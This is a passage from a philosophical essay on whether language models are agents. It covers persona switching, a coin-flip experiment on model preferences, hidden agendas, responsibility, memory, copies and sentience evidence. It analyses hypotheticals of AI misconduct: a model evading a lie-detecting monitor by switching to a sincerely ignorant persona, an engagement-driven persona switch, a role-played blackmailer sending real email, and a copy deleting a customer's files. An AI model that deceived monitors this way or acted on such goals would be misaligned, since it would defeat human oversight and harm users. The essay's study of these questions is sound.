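Suppose the personas are a historian, a comedian and a gossip, and the mechanism switches persona when it estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that the user is bored. A user's replies to the historian get shorter, the estimate rises from 20 to 60 per cent, and the gossip takes over. The user stays for another hour. The historian wanted to explain the Hanseatic League and the gossip wanted to talk about celebrities. The system behaves as if it wanted to keep the user there, although neither persona did.

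This is a minimal kind of aim. If users began to find the switching tiresome, a fixed mechanism would keep switching and drive them away, so it would fail Kenton's test of agency, as the thermostat did. Marks and colleagues similarly expect that any goal such a mechanism had would be predictable from its training and might not carry over to unfamiliar situations. They add that the output would always sound like one persona or another.

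Still, if anything here pursues engagement, it is the combination of personas, boredom estimate and switching rule. This fits Christian List's claim that agency belongs to a system as a whole. A committee can decide on something that none of its members favours, and in the same way the whole system could be trying to keep the user there even if questioning the historian and the gossip in turn showed that neither was.

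List's claim also fits Smallville's language agents, whose plans are stored in files outside the model. But applying it requires a way to decide where the system ends. Maria's two chats share a memory, so if the second chat saves the note "Maria is leaving her job", the first may start helping her write a resignation letter. Counting them as one system then helps us predict what both will do. If they never read each other's notes, we have little reason to count them as one system just because they share a file.

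### The coin-flip experiment

Marks and colleagues tested whether preferences show up when the Assistant isn't speaking. They wrote a message in which a user offers one of two tasks, depending on a coin. In one version, heads meant working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water as harmfully as possible. The message broke off just as the user was about to report how the coin had landed, and the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to continue it. It gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. (The rest went to other words.)

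The experiment paired each of five tasks the model preferred with each of five it disliked, once with the preferred task on heads and once with it on tails, which made 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 prompts. The model generally gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability. Before post-training, the same model mostly gave the two outcomes about even odds, which is correct for a fair coin.

The views explain this differently. If the network has aims of its own, post-training may have given it preferences that match the Assistant's. If it is a neutral simulator, the Assistant's traits may have leaked into its predictions about everyone, including the user. Marks and colleagues also consider that the network may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers, which would make the preference a feature of the plot and not of any character. They offer no explanation based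 on selecting among personas. A defender of that view might say the selection mechanism had picked the Assistant for the user's lines too, but this is hard to distinguish from leakage.

Marks and colleagues think the result counts against the extreme view that a post-trained model only predicts text, but they don't think observations like this one help much in choosing among the remaining views. This seems right, because on the first explanation the network shares the Assistant's preferences, so the experiment couldn't reveal a hidden agenda even if there were one. Post-training may also simply have taught the model to steer away from any text likely to lead to something dangerous. Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject every time it had to continue a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, though no assistant appeared in the text. A test could offer two harmless tasks, one interesting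 and one tedious. If the coin still came up for the interesting task more often, an aversion to dangerous text wouldn't explain it.

When Marks and colleagues typed a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as if it were part of a computer file. A network with its own agenda behind the assistant character might show some sign of it when the chat format is removed, but this output looked like ordinary text prediction. This is only modest evidence against a hidden agenda, because a network patient enough to conceal one would behave the same way.

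### Whether a missing homunculus should reassure anyone

Some people in debates about AI safety find it reassuring that nobody has found a homunculus inside a language model. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A language model will pursue harmful goals only if it contains an inner agent that has goals of its own and predicts text merely as a means to them.
2. Researchers have found no such agent, and models haven't come to look more as if they contained one as they have improved.
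3. Therefore we have little reason to fear that language models will pursue harmful goals.

There is good reason to accept the second premise for models that have only been pretrained, because the text they learn from is already written, so a model gains nothing in training by steering a story towards an ending that is easier to predict. This reason is much weaker for post-training that rewards results. Marks and colleagues point out that networks have learned to play Go at a superhuman level through rewards alone, starting from random parameters and with no human games to imitate. Whatever pursues victory in those networks didn't come from a persona. Marks and colleagues expect post-training mostly to reuse the personas a model already has, because that is the simplest way to produce a helpful assistant, but they think this could change as companies do more post-training.

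The first premise is the weaker one. The system in the engagement example has no inner agent, but it could still keep a lonely teenager up all night. A persona can also have harmful goals without an inner agent behind it. If a model plays a blackmailer and its harness gives it an email account, the victim gets a real email even though the model was only playing a part.

Adding tools can also extend what a system can pursue without adding an internal chooser. Suppose someone asks a language model for a short password and supplies only its hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. If the model must answer at once, it can only guess. The same model, with the same weights, could try millions of passwords until one matched if it were in a harness that runs programs.

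The absence of a homunculus therefore gives some reassurance about one danger, a hidden planner with alien aims, but very little about the rest. Where an aim is located still matters for dealing with it. If all of a system's aims are the Assistant's, then making the system's intentions safe means giving one fairly human character good intentions, and developers can study that character with concepts they already have. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that relying on this is risky because the theory of personas is incomplete.

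Marks and colleagues give an example of what a developer could miss. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A company trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob is sincere when he says he doesn't know who won the marathon, so a monitor that looked for a lying persona would find nothing wrong.

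## Where the comparison between humans and machines fails

Whichever part of an AI system we pick, we still need a reason to call it an agent. The parity reply doesn't provide one. It argues that people are agents even though nobody finds a chooser in their heads, so machines could be agents too. Both this argument and the absent-chooser argument are missing a step.

| | Argument that language models are not agents | Argument that language models are agents |
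|---|---|---|
| What we find | Language models have no internal chooser | Language models have no internal chooser, but neither do humans, who are agents |
| What we would also need | Every agent has an internal chooser | Language models have whatever does make humans agents |

The parity reply challenges the step in the left-hand column, and it succeeds if humans have no internal chooser. The evidence from brains is incomplete because researchers have mostly studied quick decisions, but Ryle's regress is a separate reason to doubt that every agent contains another agent. A sceptic could say the whole person is the chooser. But then a whole language model could also be a chooser, even if none of its parts is one.

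Nothing in the parity reply supplies the step in the right-hand column. Toasters have no internal chooser either, and they are not agents.

The absent-chooser argument has another weakness in its second premise, that a language model contains *only* a computation and a random draw. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) calls this kind of move the "Just an X" fallacy. A van Gogh is pigment in oil, but it doesn't follow that it is only that. A sceptic might add that the computation explains everything the model does. If "everything" includes answering our questions, the explanation gives us no reason to deny that the model answers them. If it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed that the model doesn't answer questions, which is the point in dispute.

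### Commitments a system can own

A sceptic can give up the internal chooser and still argue that machines lack something people have. Keshet does this in five steps:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Such an agent must have states that mean something to it (intrinsic intentionality), and it must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. An agent of this kind has the free will that responsibility requires.
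4. Transformers, the type of network that most language models use, meet neither condition in step 2.
5. Therefore transformers are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The first step rests on cases like that of a man who deliberately deceives someone. Unlike a man who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure, he has committed himself to a course of action, and we can ask him to justify it. For the second step, Keshet contrasts a person who mistakenly thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room. The thermometer is faulty but not mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it.

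Keshet supports the fourth step by pointing out that transformers learn statistical patterns in text, without contact with the things the words stand for. He says that a model doesn't endorse its output, and that the random draw adds "indeterminacy, not authorship". Some models write out several lines of reasoning and select the answer that comes up most often. He thinks this is still statistical selection, because the model doesn't recognise the reasons as reasons.

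Keshet considers several objections. Followers of Dennett will say that if we can predict a system well by attributing beliefs to it, it has them. Keshet replies that predicting a system well doesn't make its states mean anything to it. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so a machine could have one. He replies that a machine could match a human's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. This is a good answer to someone who thinks behaviour is enough, but functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. Compatibilists, who think free will can exist in a deterministic world, require only that actions respond to reasons in the right way. Keshet says his account is compatible with this, but that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what a transformer does.

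Contrary to this last reply, calling a process statistical doesn't settle whether it is reasoning. The reply assumes that a statistical process can't respond to reasons. But a monkey that judges moving dots seems to add up noisy evidence, which is a statistical process, and that evidence is its reason for looking left or right. Similarly, a network that learned to play Sokoban from rewards forms plans that direct its moves.

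Keshet also says that training doesn't use sampling, which is true of pretraining but not of post-training. As Barandiaran and Almendros explain, models also learn from ratings of their own answers. A model that has learned to solve maths problems this way has learned from more than the patterns in human text.

Even if the whole argument succeeded, its conclusion would be about responsibility, not agency in general. A fox that raids a dustbin can't justify or disown the raid, but it still acts, though Keshet sometimes writes as if he had ruled out agency of every kind. The claim about intrinsic intentionality could count against agency too, because an agent's beliefs and desires have to be about something. But it is unclear what it takes for a state to mean something *to* a system. Perhaps the meaning must not come from outside the system. Cappelen and Dever answer that people would then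 fail this test too. Alex can believe that quarks come in three colours only because other people gave those words their meaning, and even what she sees has content partly because evolution shaped her senses. Or perhaps the system must experience the meaning, as the remarks about the thermometer suggest. The argument would then be about consciousness, and we would need a further reason to think that agency requires it.

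### Chance, memory and copies

Other sceptics point to more specific differences between people and machines. Some of these have little to do with agency, and engineers could remove some of the others.

| Difference | What it mainly concerns | Would memory, tools or further training remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The random draw happens outside the network | Agency, but only slightly | They don't need to, since greedy decoding does |
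| No lasting memory or learning between conversations | Agency over long periods, and responsibility | Memory files remove part of it, and continual training might remove the rest |
| Many copies | Responsibility | No |
| Goals set by others | Responsibility and reflective agency | They can't change where the goals came from, but might let the system revise them |
| No body to maintain | Agency | Not memory or tools, but possibly a new kind of training |
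| Training on human text | Evidence, above all for consciousness | No, and more human text makes it worse |

Noise in the accumulation model affects the evidence as it adds up, whereas a language model's random draw comes after the network has computed its scores. To show why this might matter, Shkolnikov imagines a machine that tosses one coin to determine whether it says it will trade on inside information, and another to determine whether it says it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it says it will trade and keep quiet. This looks like a plan to deceive, but nothing in the machine favours deception. Similarly, a language model might give the true answer a probability of 0.95, and the draw might still pick a false one. It would be wrong to infer that the model was trying to mislead us.

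This is a good reason not to read too much into a single output. But coin tosses are independent of each other, whereas a language model choosing the 300th token of a reply can build on the first 299 draws or correct them. So over a whole reply, chance plays much the same role as it does in the brain.

Memory is a more important difference. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare language model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They say his notes restore the agency he lost. This seems too strong, because without them he could still open a door to leave a room, though he couldn't pursue a plan for weeks. It would also be hard to hold him responsible for something he did last month, since he couldn't explain it or regret it.

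Memory files do for a language model roughly what the notes do for Leonard, but they don't replace everything that people get from learning. Someone who practises the piano every day becomes a better pianist, but a note saying that she has practised won't improve her playing. Similarly, saving a note doesn't change a model's parameters.

A company can run many copies of one model. This doesn't count against the agency of any copy, since if someone made an exact copy of a person, both would be agents. But it does make it harder to hold one copy responsible for what it does. Suppose one of a thousand copies deletes a customer's files during a conversation. Ending that conversation wouldn't change how the model behaves, and retraining the model would change the other 999 copies, which did nothing wrong. Giving each copy its own memory would make the copies less alike, but the company could still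 copy any of them.

### Goals that come from other people

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), van Lier proposes that an agent is something that things can be "up to". On her view, ChatGPT is at most part of a collaborative agent, because a person has to supply the prompts and judge the results. This description fits a 2023 chatbot better than a coding agent that works without anyone checking each step.

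Van Lier's example of a "self-driving laboratory" is harder to classify, and she leaves open whether it is autonomous or highly automated. An AI system generates hypotheses in a field such as chemistry, designs experiments to test them and has a robot carry them out. It works independently, but only within a narrow range and often by a method that researchers have fixed in advance. Many human jobs could be described the same way. An employer may tell a technician what to find out and which equipment to use, but still leave a good deal up to the technician.

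Cappelen and Dever compare a model's training to a child's upbringing. Children get many of their interests from their parents, but those interests are still their own. Cappelen and Dever add that ChatGPT can choose some of its own goals. If someone shows it a chess position and asks whether it would rather play to win or to lose, it can choose one and play accordingly. To the objection that it chooses only because someone asked, they reply that people, too, rarely choose an interest to serve another.

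Shkolnikov offers a better case for the sceptic. Someone who reads out a misleading script may deceive the audience, but the strategy belongs to whoever wrote it. This is right about the reader, partly because somebody else had the idea, but also because a mere reader would carry on reading if the audience stopped believing the script. Someone who had taken up the writer's goal would try different words. Whether a system pursues a goal depends on whether it adjusts what it does to achieve it, so a system can pursue a goal that came from someone else.

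Where a goal came from matters more for responsibility than for agency, because whoever set it may deserve some or all of the blame. It also matters whether the system can reconsider the goal. A person can come to reject what her parents taught her. Further training might give a model this ability, though its developers would then have influenced the standards it used to judge its goals.

### A body to keep going

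Some sceptics think that borrowed goals are never enough. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three conditions for being an agent:

- **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the line.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is a source of activity and regulates its dealings with its surroundings.
- **Normativity.** It does this according to norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standards.

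A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water. Because it has to keep this process going, sugar is good for it and some other chemicals are bad. It swims towards the sugar. The second condition doesn't require an agent to supply all the energy for its movements. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it but steers with slight movements of its wings.

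Barandiaran and colleagues defend the first condition with a regress argument. If an agent's boundary depended on an observer, the observer would be an agent whose own boundary depended on another observer, and so on. They also deny that inner modules drive an agent to act, and say instead that the agent "as a whole drives itself". So even this account, among the least favourable to AI, includes no internal chooser.

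Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model fails the first condition because people build and maintain it, and nothing it does keeps it in existence. It fails the third because its developers set its objectives and nothing is at stake for it if it misses them. It falls short on the second because it only responds to prompts, but they allow that added memory, planning and tools partly make up for this. A system with these additions writes much of the text it later responds to.

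Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI systems meet all three conditions for agency because their hardware or software distinguishes them from their surroundings, they use computing power to affect those surroundings, and they have programmed goals. This reading makes the conditions too easy to meet, since a dishwasher also has a casing, uses power and follows a program for cleaning plates. Longin also explains that a system has to generate its own norms, and a goal supplied by a programmer doesn't meet that requirement.

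It is better to question whether an agent must satisfy the conditions at all. Barandiaran and Almendros admit that if functionalism is true, it is hard to deny that language models are agents. Some of their evidence against agency is also less convincing than it was. They say that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look, but they also describe newer models that have learned to evaluate their own reasoning. They could correctly answer that developers gave the models this habit, but their objection would then again be about where norms come from.

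People also do things that endanger their survival, such as going on hunger strike. Barandiaran and Almendros can account for this because they think a person is also a network of habits that she sustains by acting on them. A philosopher writes papers partly because that is part of being a philosopher, and a hunger striker refuses food because of the person she takes herself to be. But if sustaining one's habits is enough for agency, it is less clear why an agent must be alive, and Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly say that it need not be.

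A machine might then qualify if it learned continually from what it did and lost the habits it stopped using. Memory files don't achieve this, because a saved note stays whether or not the system acts on it. Even a machine that did qualify might still have nothing at stake. But self-maintenance seems to explain how living things came to have goals better than it explains what pursuing a goal is, so a system could have agency even if its survival didn't depend on achieving its goals.

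### Learning from human text

Language models learn from text that contains many human descriptions of acting and feeling. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that the training text for GPT-3, a model from 2020, was equivalent to about two million books, the lifetime reading of 4,000 people. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch think that this undermines an important kind of evidence for feelings. In an essay on the website YFile (2023), they describe the "gaming problem", in which a system without feelings can use human text to mimic the behaviour that persuades people it has them, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

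Any sign of sentience in a language model could mean that the system is sentient or that it has learned how to persuade us, Birch writes in Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*. This problem hardly arises with animals. Birch told Undark, in *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), that it is reasonable to infer feelings from the behaviour of animals whose nervous systems resemble ours and evolved as ours did. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, he points out that nobody has to worry that a mouse knows what humans find persuasive.

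Language models learn from human writing, so a model can write "that hurts" without being in pain. People also write constantly about what they want and why they chose it, so a model's writing "I decided to" is weak evidence that it decided anything. Imitation is a less convincing explanation of what a system gets done, because a model can't get an unfamiliar program to pass its tests just by sounding like someone who is trying to.

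Cappelen and Dever make a similar point about Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but was really responding to his trainer's posture. They imagine a Clever Mathematician, who proves theorems by watching his colleagues' faces as he writes on the blackboard. They argue that although Hans can't do arithmetic, the mathematician responds to such subtle signals, and can prove so much with their help, that at some point he is a mathematician. This is plausible for abilities such as planning, though much less so for pain. Someone who can produce good plans for new problems can plan, however he learned to do it.

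The gaming problem weakens the evidence that a system has feelings, but does not show that it has none. One way around the problem is to examine the system's internal activity. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked several models about their own consciousness and checked the answers with classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. Their preliminary findings gave no reliable evidence that small models believe they are sentient, and such a belief could be false in any case.

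### Arguments from what machines lack

Cappelen and Dever are suspicious of all arguments that a machine can't have some mental feature because it lacks something else. They call such exchanges the "Game of Lacks" and describe several replies. One is that the missing thing isn't needed, which we can show by finding people who lack it too. The parity reply is an example. It also works against much of the list above, since a man with amnesia still acts, and so does an employee pursuing someone else's goal.

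Another reply accepts that the supposedly missing thing is needed, and infers from what the system does that the system has it. Suppose we have Smith's signed confession to shooting Jones, and someone objects that the murderer must own a gun and Smith doesn't. If the objector knows only that most people in the area don't own guns, we should conclude that Smith owns one. Cappelen and Dever reason in the same way that because we can see ChatGPT answering our questions, it must understand them if answering them requires understanding.

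A sceptic might respond that although some people lack one or two of the features on the list, nobody lacks them all. A restaurant can do without waiters, tables or a menu, but a place with none of these and no kitchen is probably not a restaurant. This is a fair objection to checking the differences one at a time. But the sceptic still has to explain what these features contribute to agency, because a long list of differences could just as easily describe an unfamiliar kind of agent.

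A stronger answer starts from Cappelen and Dever's concession that which way we should argue depends on which claim has the better evidence. If Smith's only known motive is a debt, and a careful search of his house and the local gun shops' records finds no gun, he may well be innocent. The models that Shkolnikov asked to make a secret choice are a similar case. The experiment showed that such a model has not yet made a choice when it names an option, even though it seems to be remembering one. The experiment was as thorough as a search can be, so we should give up the idea that the model was remembering, however natural its answer sounds.

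The evidence can also favour the machine. Researchers have found planned rhymes inside a model and changed the line by changing them, which counts against the argument that a system writing one token at a time can't have the end of a line in mind. Cappelen and Dever doubt that such findings reveal what a model is thinking. They say that if a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, you still wouldn't be thinking about Argentina. Their caution is reasonable when researchers have to interpret what a state represents. The secret choice requires no such interpretation, because the model's state before the question was the same in every run, whatever it represented. A sceptic who denies that language models have agency therefore needs a difference of this kind, one that agency depends on and that we can show exists.
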